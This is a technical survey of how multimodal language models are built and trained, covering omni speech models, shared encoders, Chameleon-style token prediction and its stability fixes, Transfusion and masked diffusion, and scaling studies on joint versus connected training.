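Qwen3-Omni also outputs speech. Like its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, it uses one transformer, the Thinker, to write the answer and another, the Talker, to speak it. The Thinker has 30 billion parameters and the Talker has 3 billion. For each 80-millisecond frame, the Talker predicts the first speech code and a small network predicts the rest. Speech can begin before the text is complete, in theory 234 milliseconds after a spoken request.

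The Talker receives the Thinker's words as ordinary text tokens, along with the Thinker's internal vectors for sounds and images. These vectors help the Talker keep a speaker's tone in a translation, for example. Because the words arrive as text, an outside program such as a safety filter can change them before the Talker speaks them.

The Thinker starts from the language model Qwen3, a vision encoder based on SigLIP 2, and an audio encoder that the Qwen Team trained on 20 million hours of sound. After the encoder stage, the next stage trains all parameters on about two trillion tokens, a quarter of them text, and the final stage uses longer sequences. Qwen3.5-Omni is trained in the same order.

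The Qwen Team claims that Qwen3-Omni performs as well in every modality as Qwen models of the same size that handle fewer modalities. To test this, the team trained three base models of equal size: one on text, one for vision, and one "Omni" model that also learned from sound. The training runs shared the same text and image data and used matched amounts of computation. The Omni model scored higher than the text model on seven of thirteen tests, the same on one, and lower on five by less than a point each. It scored higher than the vision model on nine of twelve tests, and its largest drop was 2.4 points, on a video test.

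That is good evidence for base models of one size, but how far it applies to late alignment is less clear. The team credits the result to mixing modalities early in text pretraining, yet it describes Qwen3-Omni's own training as starting from the parameters of Qwen3, an existing language model.

The released models don't match their text-only counterparts as closely. The conversational version scored lower than the corresponding text model on ten of eleven text tests, including 76.0 against 90.0 on logic puzzles. Later fine-tuning, which the base-model comparison leaves out, may be the cause. The gap looks smaller in the next generation. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the larger model trails its text counterpart on twelve of fourteen tests, but by less than three points on all except one. Testing whether connecting separately trained parts lowers quality relative to joint training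 would need separate comparisons.

### One encoder for images, video and sound

Both systems have one encoder for vision and another for sound. *When Does Sharing Work?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, tested whether a single encoder could do both jobs. The researchers added an input layer for sound to SigLIP 2 and trained all the parameters on captioned images, videos, sounds, and videos with sound. Each update combined the adjustments from all four kinds of data so that no modality could dominate.

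On still images, the encoder did better than the original SigLIP 2 on some tests and worse on others. Its accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult photographs rose from 79.3% to 84.1%. It became better at finding the right caption for a picture but slightly worse at finding the right picture for a caption. Its accuracy fell by one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 3.5 points on sketches.

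Video retrieval improved on all six tests, in one case from 41.3% to 54.2%, but SigLIP 2 had trained on still pictures, so the video data alone could explain much of that gain. On sound retrieval, the shared encoder scored 42.2% to the best specialist's 41.7% on one test and tied with it on another. Sun and colleagues applied an extra adjustment to the scores for these two sound tests only. They acknowledge that specialists are still better at long speech recordings and at telling similar sounds apart.

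The study shows that one set of parameters can serve images, video and sound, with modestly worse performance on some image tasks. It also concludes that joint training helps every modality, but its results don't establish this because they don't include a comparison with separate copies of the encoder trained on each kind of data. The team didn't attach the encoder to a language model, so its value inside a mixed-modality model is unknown.

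### Replaceable parts and missing details

Connecting trained parts takes little compute compared with training them. For the largest BLIP-2 model, it took less than nine days on one machine with 16 processors. One encoder can also serve many models, as SigLIP 2 does, and developers can replace parts as better ones appear. NVIDIA replaced the 12-billion-parameter language model in its previous system with the current one and added audio input. A replacement usually means training the connector again, because its parameters fit one encoder's features and one language model's vectors.

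The drawback is that the backbone receives only the image information that the encoder and connector pass on. In LLaVA's equation, *Z* depends on the picture alone, so the encoder produces the same features whether the user asks about the band on the concert poster or the start time. Using more patches helps the model read small print. Unfreezing the encoder during training on documents also helps, because reading errors then lead to updates in the encoder too. If the features don't preserve the start time, the backbone can still give a fluent answer based on what it learned from text about when concerts usually start.

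## How does one model learn to read and produce several modalities?

A connector lets a language model take in images but doesn't teach it to produce them. A model learns to produce only what its training loss makes it predict, which is text in LLaVA and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. A model that also generates images needs a loss for image tokens. Developers use three main approaches: predicting discrete image codes in order, as if they were words; predicting words while removing noise from continuous image tokens; and filling in hidden tokens of every modality over several passes.

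### Every token in order

Most current models that predict everything in order derive from Meta's Chameleon. Its vocabulary of 65,536 tokens includes the 8,192 image codes, so the word "bus" and a code for a patch of red paint are entries in the same list. Lin and colleagues, who built on Chameleon, describe a single transformer trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text and images with the ordinary next-token loss. The model learns to generate images from text when captions come before their pictures, and to describe images when the pictures come first.

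*Emu3.5*, from the Beijing research institute BAAI, applies the same method to video. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model with 34.1 billion parameters and a list of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image codes. More than half of its training data comes from 63 million internet videos, as still frames alternating with the transcript of the speech. A single picture can take up 4,096 codes, far more than the sentence beside it, so the team gave image tokens half the weight in the loss:

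$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for text} \\ 0.5 & \text{for images} \end{cases}$$

The model is a case of late alignment, though the team calls it natively multimodal. Its training started from the language model Qwen3, but then continued for another 13 trillion tokens.

Generating 4,096 codes one at a time is slow. After the main training, the team trained the model on a few billion more tokens so that it predicts a picture's codes in parallel, with attention in both directions, while still writing text in order. This made generating each picture about 20 times faster, with no loss of quality in the team's tests.

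*LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, extends in-order prediction to sound and uses richer image codes. Each image position has eight residual codes from codebooks of 16,384 entries. Together the codes carry up to 112 bits, compared with 13 in Chameleon. The model adds the learned vectors of the eight codes to make one input token, because giving each code its own place in the sequence would make images eight times as long. For output, the backbone takes one step per position, and a small extra transformer turns the result into eight codes.

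LongCat-Next scored 83.1 on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about pictures, ahead of a Qwen model that specialises in understanding images and has a similar number of active parameters. This suggests that discrete codes need not make a model worse at comprehension. But LongCat-Next's codes come from the features of an encoder that had already learned from language, whereas Chameleon's tokeniser mainly learned to rebuild pictures.

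### Why Chameleon's training became unstable

Meta's researchers found that Chameleon's larger models and longer training runs tended to break down. In *Chameleon*, their slides for a Georgia Tech course, Zhu, Loza and Zhu summarise the explanation as competition between modalities. Text and image tokens pass through the same parameters, and each modality can gain influence if its vectors grow slightly larger. This growth occurs wherever the network uses a softmax, the exponential formula that turns scores into weights adding up to one. The network uses a softmax in every attention layer and in the final step, which gives each possible next token a probability.

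A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the next-token loss doesn't stop the scores from all rising together. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) gives an example in which scores of 760, 752 and 750 produce the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. But computers store large numbers less precisely. Chameleon's training used bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 512 and 1,024 are four apart, so 752 and 750 would round to the same number. In attention, if the differences between scores also grow, almost all the weight goes to a single token. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) links this to divergence, in which the loss shoots up during training and doesn't recover.

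The most important fix for attention was query-key normalisation, or QK-norm. It rescales every query and key before comparing them:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{\text{LN}(q_i) \cdot \text{LN}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The function LN subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, which gives every vector of $d$ entries a length of $\sqrt{d}$. Before any learned rescaling, no score can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 11 when $d = 128$.

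For the final softmax, the researchers added a small penalty called z-loss. With $y_j$ as the score of token *j* in the list,

$$L_z = c\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

Scores of 760, 752 and 750 give a log *Z* of about 760, while 12, 4 and 2 give about 12, so the penalty for the larger set is about 4,000 times as large. The team also moved the normalisation steps to limit the output of each attention and feed-forward layer. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to the 7-billion-parameter model.

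Text-only models can drift in the same way. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the drift in final scores in small language models and found that z-loss fixed it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) cites Chameleon among its reasons for using z-loss in a text-only model, with *c* set to 0.0001.

The changes that stabilized training also hurt performance on text. In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Chameleon's method at 760 million parameters and measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. It was 10.1 for a plain language model, 11.0 after the stability changes, which included a lower learning rate, and 11.8 when the model was also trained to predict image codes. Slightly more than half of the total increase therefore came from the changes that made training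 possible.

### Two losses in one network

Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, proposed a way to avoid image codes. Their Transfusion models predict text as usual but keep images continuous and learn to remove noise from them. In its current form the method uses flow matching for images. The text loss, $L_{\text{text}}$, is the usual next-token loss, averaged over the text tokens alone. For the image loss, the network receives a mixture of the image *x* and noise ε, with a random noise level *t* between 0 and 1, and predicts the direction from image to noise:

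$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, \text{context}) - (\varepsilon - x) \rVert^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and the context includes any text before the image. Training minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{image}}$$

The original Transfusion used an older diffusion loss, in which the network predicts the noise ε, and set λ to 5. Tong and colleagues replaced this loss with flow matching and set λ to 3. One loss measures how improbable the model rated the correct word, and the other measures a squared distance. There is no natural conversion between them, so the weight λ is a practical choice.

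The attention mask also has to serve both modalities. Token *i* may attend to token *j* if *j* comes no later in the sequence, or if both belong to the same image. Suppose the training example is the sentence "A red bus waits" followed by a photo, with a marker token at the start and end of the photo. With only two patches, the mask looks like this:

| Attending token | "waits" | start marker | patch 1 | patch 2 | end marker |
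|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waits" | yes | no | no | no | no |
| start marker | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| patch 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| patch 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| end marker | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This mask differs from an ordinary causal mask only in letting patch 1 attend to patch 2. In a real image, it lets every pair of patches attend to each other. When Zhou and colleagues switched from a causal mask to this one in a 760-million-parameter model, the FID of its pictures improved from 61.3 to 20.3. Switching masks made almost no difference when they added convolutional layers around the transformer, because those layers already passed information between patches in both directions.

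### One training example, from loss to picture

A real photo takes up 256 tokens in Tong and colleagues' model. If each word of the sentence is one token, the losses fall as follows:

| Input | What the network predicts there | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "A", "red", "bus" | the next word | text |
| "waits" | the start marker | text |
| start marker | nothing | none |
| 256 noisy patches | the direction from image to noise | image |
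| end marker | the first word of any text that follows | text |

All 256 patches get the same noise level. Suppose one number in a patch is 0.8, its noise is −0.4 and *t* is 0.25. The network receives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the network predicts −1.0, the squared error for that number is 0.04.

The image loss also changes how the network processes the sentence. Because the patches attend to "red", when the model gets the colour of the bus wrong, training adjusts the parameters that computed the keys and values for that word. The text loss updates the same parameters, so each training step combines the gradients from both losses.

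Placing the picture before its caption is a problem because the words then attend to a noisy picture. Zhou and colleagues put the caption first in 80% of examples, and found that capping the noise at half of the schedule worked better for the other 20%. In the 760-million-parameter model, the cap raised the captioning score, which compares generated captions with human ones, from 25.4 to 29.4.

To generate a picture, the model starts by writing text one token at a time. When it produces the start marker, the software switches methods and adds 256 tokens of pure noise to the sequence. The backbone predicts a direction for all of them at once, and the software takes a small step the opposite way:

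$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta \cdot v_\theta(x_t, t, \text{context})$$

The result overwrites the old patches. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps, so Δ is 0.04. In the numerical example, a perfect prediction of −1.2 would restore 0.5 to its original value, 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8. A decoder then turns the finished tokens into pixels, the software adds the end marker, and the model resumes generating text. Later words can attend to the finished picture.

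Most systems also use classifier-free guidance to make the picture follow the text more closely. During training, Tong and colleagues removed the context from 10% of examples. At run time the network makes one prediction with the text and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + 3\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

This doubles the computation to 50 passes of the backbone. Chameleon needs 1,024 passes for a picture, although each processes only one new token.

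Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods with matched data, computation and image compressors. At 7 billion parameters, Transfusion's pictures had an FID of 16.8 against 29.6 for Chameleon's method (lower is better), and it needed about 3% of the computation to match Chameleon's score. It was also better at text, with a perplexity of 7.7 against 8.4. They suggest this may be because image codes compete with words in the final softmax, or because removing noise takes up less of the network's capacity. The Chameleon models in this test used one code per image position, while LongCat-Next uses eight, so the gap may not be the same size for LongCat-Next.

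### Filling in masked tokens

Masked diffusion keeps discrete tokens for every modality but gives up the fixed order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynin-Omni*, describe a model of about 8 billion parameters from Seoul National University that accepts text, images, video and speech and produces all of these except video. During training, software picks a masking rate *t* between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability *t*. The network predicts the originals, with attention in both directions throughout the sequence:

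$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{masked sequence})\right]$$

The factor 1/*t* gives easy cases, which have few hidden tokens, about the same total weight as hard cases, which have many. In a sequence of 260 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 26 tokens with a weight of 10 each, while a rate of 0.9 hides about 234 with a weight of about 1.1 each. The total weight is about 260 in both cases.

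The choice of which tokens to hide determines the task. Hiding the answer to a question about a photo gives visual question answering, and hiding the photo's codes while leaving its caption gives image generation. At run time the target starts fully masked. The network predicts all of its tokens, the software keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest again, and the process repeats. Dynin-Omni does this for a whole image at once but works through text and speech in blocks, because their order matters more. A model that predicts tokens in order can't revise a sentence it has already written, but Dynin-Omni can fill in text, image and speech together, so a detail in a half-finished picture can still change the sentence about it.

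The drawback is that the software has to choose the number of masked positions before the length of the answer is known. The model fills leftover positions with an end token. When Kim and colleagues trained the model to predict end tokens before it had learned the new modalities, it stopped too early. When they left end tokens out for too long, it repeated itself. They therefore introduced end tokens after the first of three training stages. The first stage trained only the new modalities, video and speech, which can weaken older skills. To counter this, the team then averaged the parameters of the shared transformer, with 60% from the original model and 40% from the new one.

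On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, Dynin-Omni scored 52.8, against 28.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, 31.6 for Emu3 and 55.3 for BAGEL, a model that combines next-token prediction with noise removal. On text-only competition mathematics it scored 47.4, against 60.8 for the similarly sized Qwen3. The scores show that masked diffusion is workable, but they can't isolate its contribution because the models also differ in age, data and starting point. Others are scaling up the method. An and colleagues list LLaDA2.0-Uni, a 16-billion-parameter model that uses about 1 billion parameters for each token and both accepts and produces text, images and audio.

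### What the modalities share

None of these losses determines which parameters the modalities share. In nearly all current designs, tokens of every kind attend to one another. The designs differ in the parameters that process each token before and after that exchange:

| Design | Query, key and value matrices | Feed-forward layers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | one set | one | Transfusion |
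| Open mixture of experts | one set | one pool for all tokens | LongCat-Next |
| Experts by modality | one set | a group for each modality | MoMa |
| Separate feed-forward layers | one set | one for each modality | Tong and colleagues' default |
| Two towers | one set for each tower | one for each tower | BAGEL |

A separate feed-forward layer for each modality adds parameters but no computation per token, since each token still passes through only one. Lin and colleagues' MoMa has four feed-forward experts for text and four for images. The token's modality determines the group, and a learned router distributes tokens within it. During training, each expert is assigned the tokens in the batch with the highest router scores for that expert, which keeps the experts' workloads equal. But a token's route can then depend on later tokens, which don't exist yet during generation. Lin and colleagues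 therefore train extra routers afterwards to predict the assignment from the token alone.

In an open mixture of experts, training determines which experts process which modalities. LongCat-Next's router, for example, can send image, sound and text tokens to the same experts. Tong and colleagues also tried a compromise with 256 experts, in which each token always uses one expert reserved for its modality and 15 others that the router selects.

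The two-tower design, also called a mixture of transformers, separates almost everything except the exchange of information itself. If *m(i)* is the tower that handles token *i*, its query is

$$q_i = W_Q^{m(i)} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the token's current vector. Keys and values work the same way. Attention then compares queries from one tower with keys from both, so the towers exchange information in every block. In BAGEL (2025), this gives 14 billion parameters in total, of which each token uses 7 billion. Tong and colleagues note that two towers have worked well for developers who start from a finished language model. One likely reason is that a separate tower can learn to draw without overwriting the parameters that handle language.

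Like Janus, BAGEL has two image encoders. According to *PixelUMM* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a photo for editing enters the model as both features and autoencoder latents. This roughly doubles the number of image tokens, and the extra tokens build up over a long conversation with many pictures.

*Context Unrolling in Omni Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended BAGEL with a mixture of experts, video and 3D geometry. The resulting model, Omni, can add its own notes to the sequence before generating an image. On a test of prompts with several requirements, its score for meeting every requirement in a prompt rose from 29 to 44 when it first wrote a long description, and to 53 when it also produced discrete visual tokens as a rough plan.

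### Working directly on pixels

Several 2026 models do without both of the encoders BAGEL uses, and instead read and generate images as raw pixels. One of the first was Tuna-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from April. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) credits Tuna-2 with finding that generating pixels directly can match generating an autoencoder's latents.

SenseNova-U1 uses two convolutional layers to turn each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and a small output network to turn tokens back into pixels. Between the convolutional layers and the output network are two towers, one for text and clean images and one for noisy images. Noisy tokens can attend to clean ones but not the reverse, which avoids Transfusion's problem of captions that depend on noisy pictures. The paper mainly compares SenseNova-U1 with models that only understand images, and reports that it rivals the best of them while also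 generating pictures. It also reports that SenseNova-U1 outperforms earlier open models that do both.

Raw patches are large, and that makes noise hard to predict. A 32-by-32 patch holds 3,072 colour values, while one version of SenseNova-U1 has internal vectors of only 2,048 numbers. As Zheng and colleagues showed for long image features, a network can't carry independent noise in more directions than its vectors have entries. Clean patches are much more regular, so SenseNova-U1 and PixelUMM predict the clean patch $\hat{x}$ instead and calculate the direction from it:

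$$\hat{v} = \frac{x_t - \hat{x}}{t}$$

Dividing by a very small *t* would magnify tiny errors, so PixelUMM never divides by less than 0.05.

PixelUMM, from NVIDIA and the University of Waterloo, extends the approach to video. It uses one linear layer at the input and one at the output, and treats four consecutive frames of a 16-by-16-pixel area as one token, so a single token can capture movement. If a video has fewer than four frames a second, the model samples one frame a second and processes each as a still image. The final training stage combines three losses, with weights of 1 for text, 10 for images and 30 for video.

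Wei and colleagues report competitive results on image and video tasks, but their most informative comparison is between patch sizes. An image split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels needs four times as many tokens as one split into patches of 32 by 32. With the same number of tokens per training step, the model with smaller patches therefore trained on a quarter as many images. It still reached a lower error, so smaller patches make generating images easier to learn.

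A model without an encoder can still start from pretrained parameters. PixelUMM starts from those of Qwen3, and SenseNova-U1 from those of NEO, an earlier model that understood text and images. The pixel layers in both must adapt to the model's earlier language training, so their results can't show whether a model benefits from learning all its modalities together from the start.

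## Is joint training better than connecting parts trained separately?

Comparing finished models can't settle this question, because jointly trained and connected models usually also differ in data, size and computing budget. Since April 2025, several research groups have trained families of smaller models that differ in one respect at a time. Their experiments separately examine whether to keep the image encoder, whether to train the parts beforehand or together, and whether to introduce images early or late.

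### Scaling with and without an encoder

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Shukor and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University fitted one to models of 0.3 to 4 billion parameters:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. The loss is an average over plain text, captioned images and web documents that mix text with pictures. For models without an encoder, the fit gave α = 0.301 and β = 0.335, close to published values for text-only models. The formula predicted the loss of 8-billion-parameter models excluded from the fit with an average error of about 0.6%.

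Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so every budget *C* has a best split between a larger model and more data. With the best split, loss falls as about the −0.049 power of compute, with or without an encoder. The best model size grows as $C^{0.526}$ without an encoder and $C^{0.636}$ with one. For 100 times more compute, the fitted exponents imply these changes:

| | Without encoder | With encoder |
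|---|---|---|
| Loss | 20% lower | 20% lower |
| Best number of parameters | 11 times as many | 19 times as many |
| Best number of training tokens | 8.8 times as many | 8.4 times as many |

The figure of 19 is doubtful. Parameters times tokens should grow about as fast as compute. 11 times 8.8 is roughly 100, as expected, but 19 times 8.4 is about 160. Shukor and colleagues state elsewhere that the ratio of parameters to tokens grows as the 0.076 power of compute in the encoder design, which would mean about 12 times as many parameters. When they refitted the law to resampled sets of models, the size exponent had a standard deviation of 0.088, not much less than the gap of 0.110 between the designs. The equal rate of improvement is therefore better supported than the difference in model size.

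In these runs, both the encoder and the backbone started from random parameters. The comparison therefore shows the effect of putting an encoder in front of the backbone, but it doesn't test the main attraction of connecting separate parts, which is that they are already trained.

### What the encoder contributes

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, separated the benefit of an encoder's earlier training from the benefit of having extra parameters for images. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, trained every part themselves on common data, with backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. They compared models at equal lifetime compute, which adds up the compute $C_s$ of every stage *s* before instruction tuning, including any earlier training of the encoder:

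$$C_{\text{lifetime}} = \sum_s C_s$$

Pretraining the encoder brought little benefit. The team tried four ways of pretraining an encoder for a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, two of which taught the encoder to write captions. The results were about the same as for an encoder trained from scratch with the backbone when pretraining took up to 15% of the budget, and clearly worse when it took 60%. Even when the team didn't count the encoder's pretraining toward the budget, more of it improved object recognition but not answers to questions about pictures. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, already uses an encoder trained from scratch with its backbone.

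Models without the encoder did about as well on text but worse on visual questions. Brown and colleagues then enlarged the backbone by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the missing encoder. This improved text scores but didn't close the visual gap, which was widest for reading text and charts. Putting the visual parameters in image-only modules in the backbone's first layers worked about as well as putting them in a separate encoder, and could also shorten the wait for the first word of an answer.

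This contradicts the finding by Shukor and colleagues at Apple that models without an encoder do as well or slightly better. To explain the difference, Brown and colleagues suggest that Apple's encoder may have learned too slowly, and that averaging the loss over text, captions and mixed documents may have hidden a visual weakness. The first suggestion is plausible, because Shukor and colleagues list results for encoder learning rates of a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the normal rate, but none for the full rate. The second can't be the whole explanation, because after fine-tuning, Apple's 1.5-billion-parameter model without an encoder also averaged slightly higher on visual questions than the one with an encoder (47.6% against 46.8%).

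For visual questions, the newer study gives better evidence because it covers larger models and scores them on sixteen visual tests. It also found that the encoder stayed ahead when the learning rate was varied from half to twice the chosen value.

### Starting from a finished language model

In a separate experiment, Shukor and colleagues tested whether it helps to start from a pretrained language model. They continued training DCLM-1B, which had already been trained on more than two trillion tokens, on images and text, and compared it with a model trained from scratch on the same kind of data. The from-scratch model caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and mixed documents. The team concludes that training from scratch could be more efficient once the language model's earlier training is counted.

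For a developer who already has the language model, the two trillion tokens of training are already done, and starting again could take another trillion just to catch up. In another test, Apple started both designs from a pretrained language model but gave the connected one a pretrained CLIP encoder as well. With longer training, the model without an encoder could match the connected one on text and mixed documents, but the gap on captions was harder to close.

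Brown and colleagues also started some models from a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a new encoder and models with image-only modules inside the backbone still performed about equally well, but the model without dedicated visual parameters fell further behind than it had when trained from scratch. A developer can therefore reuse a pretrained language model without reusing an existing encoder.

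Connected designs remain common because language models are expensive to train. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) notes that most vision-language models still join a pretrained language model to a separately pretrained encoder. Even in a study of joint learning, *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), Wu, Diao and colleagues began with the language model Qwen3-1.7B because their tests required reasoning skills that would have taken a lot of data and compute to train from scratch. Connected systems also perform well, as the small gap between Qwen3.5-Omni and its text-only counterpart showed.

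### How images affect text

Joint training could make a model worse at language if images compete with text for the same parameters. Tong and colleagues tested this by training models on 520 billion tokens of text each, and most of the models also trained on 520 billion tokens of visual data. Compared with the text-only model, text prediction was slightly better when they added video without accompanying text and slightly worse when they added captioned images.

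The researchers suspect that the captions harm text prediction because they are written differently from ordinary web text. They measured the distance between three sets of captions and the main training text in an embedding space, where 0 means the same direction. Ordinary web captions scored 0.196, captions from a stock-photo collection 0.215, and captions rewritten by a model 0.286. The two more distant sets did more damage to text prediction. Three sets are too few to establish a rule, but the video result shows that visual data need not harm language performance. All the mixtures slightly worsened prediction on a second collection of text that was less like the training data.

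*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, an August 2026 study from Meta, found that training on video, as well as photographs, made text prediction slightly worse. Its models trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images. Compared with a text-only model, perplexity rose by 0.052 with video frames and by 0.075 with photographs, but fell by 0.211 with images of a single solid colour. A solid colour contains no information about the text, so the improvement must have come from the extra training task itself. The team's longer runs had perplexities of around 16, so all these changes amount to less than 2%. Differences in data and training length could explain why the two studies disagree about such a small effect from video.

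The researchers then tested which parameters the modalities should share. To make the effects easier to see, they paired web text with solid colours when measuring text, and photographs with strings of repeated letters when measuring images. The table gives the change from a model trained on one modality alone, and lower is better in both columns:

| Arrangement | Text perplexity | Image loss |
|---|---|---|
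| Everything shared | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Separate feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Everything separate | about 0 | about 0 |

Sharing everything made the model worse at both modalities. Giving each modality its own feed-forward layers made it better at both, but most of that gain disappeared when the modalities could no longer attend to each other. The researchers attribute this to feed-forward layers handling modality-specific processing, while shared attention lets the modalities build on each other.

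Separate layers may outperform full sharing partly because they give the model more parameters. The gain also depends on the simple data. The model that lost 0.075 when it learned from photographs already had separate feed-forward layers, so these layers reduce the competition between real text and real images but don't remove it.

Dividing a model's parameters by modality in advance may not be best. Apple's mixture-of-experts models did better when a router could send any token to any expert than when each expert was fixed to text or images. Tong and colleagues also got better text and images from learned routing than from two separate towers.

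Joint training continues to do little harm to text performance as compute grows. At 10²¹ arithmetic operations, Tong and colleagues' ordinary joint model had a slightly better text perplexity than a text-only model, 13.3 against 13.6. With a mixture of experts, the joint model was slightly worse, at 12.3 against 12.0.

### Why images need more data than text

For models without an encoder, Apple's team also fitted separate scaling laws for text and for captioned images. The best model size grows with compute $C$ at almost the same rate for both, as $C^{0.525}$ for text and $C^{0.520}$ for captioned images. However, those models could only output text, so even the loss on captioned images measured how well they predicted words. Tong and colleagues also measured how well their models generated images. At each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and found which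 size gave the lowest loss for text and which for images.

| | Best parameters grow as | Best tokens grow as | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $C^{0.47}$ | $C^{0.53}$ | 8.7 times the parameters, 11 times the tokens |
| Images | $C^{0.37}$ | $C^{0.63}$ | 5.5 times the parameters, 18 times the tokens |

In other words, extra compute for images is better spent on more examples, while text benefits almost equally from more examples and a larger model. The difference matters more as models grow. Dividing the two exponents in each row gives the best number of tokens for a model of a given size:

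$$D_{\text{text}} \propto N^{0.53/0.47} = N^{1.13}, \qquad D_{\text{image}} \propto N^{0.63/0.37} = N^{1.70}$$

The best ratio of image tokens to text tokens therefore grows as about $N^{0.57}$. It is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at one billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. A developer of a very large joint model would have to train on too little image data or more text than necessary.

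A mixture of experts reduces this conflict because it adds parameters without increasing the computation per token. In Tong and colleagues' models, it raised the exponent for text tokens from 0.53 to 0.59, but the exponent for images only from 0.63 to 0.64. The router also assigned many more experts to text than to images, even though training encouraged equal use of all experts. This fits the idea that language needs more parameters, perhaps because it involves more separate things to store, but the scaling laws don't explain the difference. They also come from measurements of much smaller models, so the figure for a trillion parameters is a long extrapolation.

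### When to add images

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* varied when images enter training. Every model trained on a trillion tokens. One trained on an equal mix of text and visual data throughout, while the others trained on text alone for the first 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens. The later the images came, the worse the models did at generating pictures and answering most kinds of visual question. Text scores improved as the text-only phase grew longer, but hardly changed between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

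These runs can't isolate the effect of timing, because the models that started visual training later also trained on less visual data. The model that mixed the modalities from the start trained on 500 billion tokens of visual data, and the one that started visual training latest trained on only 100 billion. A model with a fifth of the visual training would probably do worse at visual tasks whenever that training took place.

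The researchers avoided this problem when they compared two models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens. One model's training included images from the start, while the other's included them only after the 60% mark, but both used the same total amount of image data.

| Test (higher is better) | Images from the start | Images after 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 52.86 | 51.78 |
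| Visual questions, average | 41.42 | 40.66 |
| Text and charts in images | 25.15 | 26.22 |
| Image generation, DPG-Bench | 0.676 | 0.672 |
| Image generation, GenEval | 0.467 | 0.471 |

With equal visual data, most of the penalty disappears, and the model that started late does better on two of these rows. The study used one random seed for all its runs, so it doesn't measure how much two otherwise identical models would differ by chance. A gap of less than a point on visual questions could be noise.

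Even the difference on text may have another cause. Visual data made up half of the total, and the model that started on it late was trained on all of it in the last 40% of training. Unless each training step used more data by then, that period included no text, so the model may have forgotten some of what it had learned.

The study also looks inside the models for a reason why late images might do worse. It uses the term "vision laziness" for a pattern in which a model with mature language skills makes little use of its visual parameters and relies on its language prior, meaning what it expects from text alone. To look for this pattern, the team took models that had trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text and gave each the same further 200 billion tokens, half of them visual. The feed-forward layers for images started from random parameters in every case. After a longer text phase,

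- these layers produced smaller output vectors, both during training and in use;
- the markers that open and close an image had smaller embedding vectors;
- the model directed less of its attention to image tokens.

The objection about unequal visual data doesn't apply to these measurements, since every model received 100 billion visual tokens. But they don't directly show that the models processed images less well. A layer can make a useful change with a small vector, especially in a network whose other parts already work. The share of attention is stronger evidence, but it has a similar weakness. The model without a text phase was trained on only 100 billion text tokens, compared with 900 billion for the model with the longest text phase. It may have attended more to the image because it had learned less about language.

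Brown and colleagues provide better evidence that delaying image training is itself harmful. They trained models on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of training while keeping the total number of captioned images fixed. Scores on visual questions, a direct measure of visual ability, clearly fell.

The main evidence for training on text first comes from a 2025 paper, *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* started with a language model that had completed 80% of its text training, then trained it on 28 billion more tokens with different shares of image data. Adding images improved the model's visual scores and preserved its text scores, a benefit that didn't appear in the same way when training started from scratch. Training on images alone made both sets of scores worse. The visual stage was much shorter than in Meta's experiments, and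 a model with little training on images may benefit more from learning language first.

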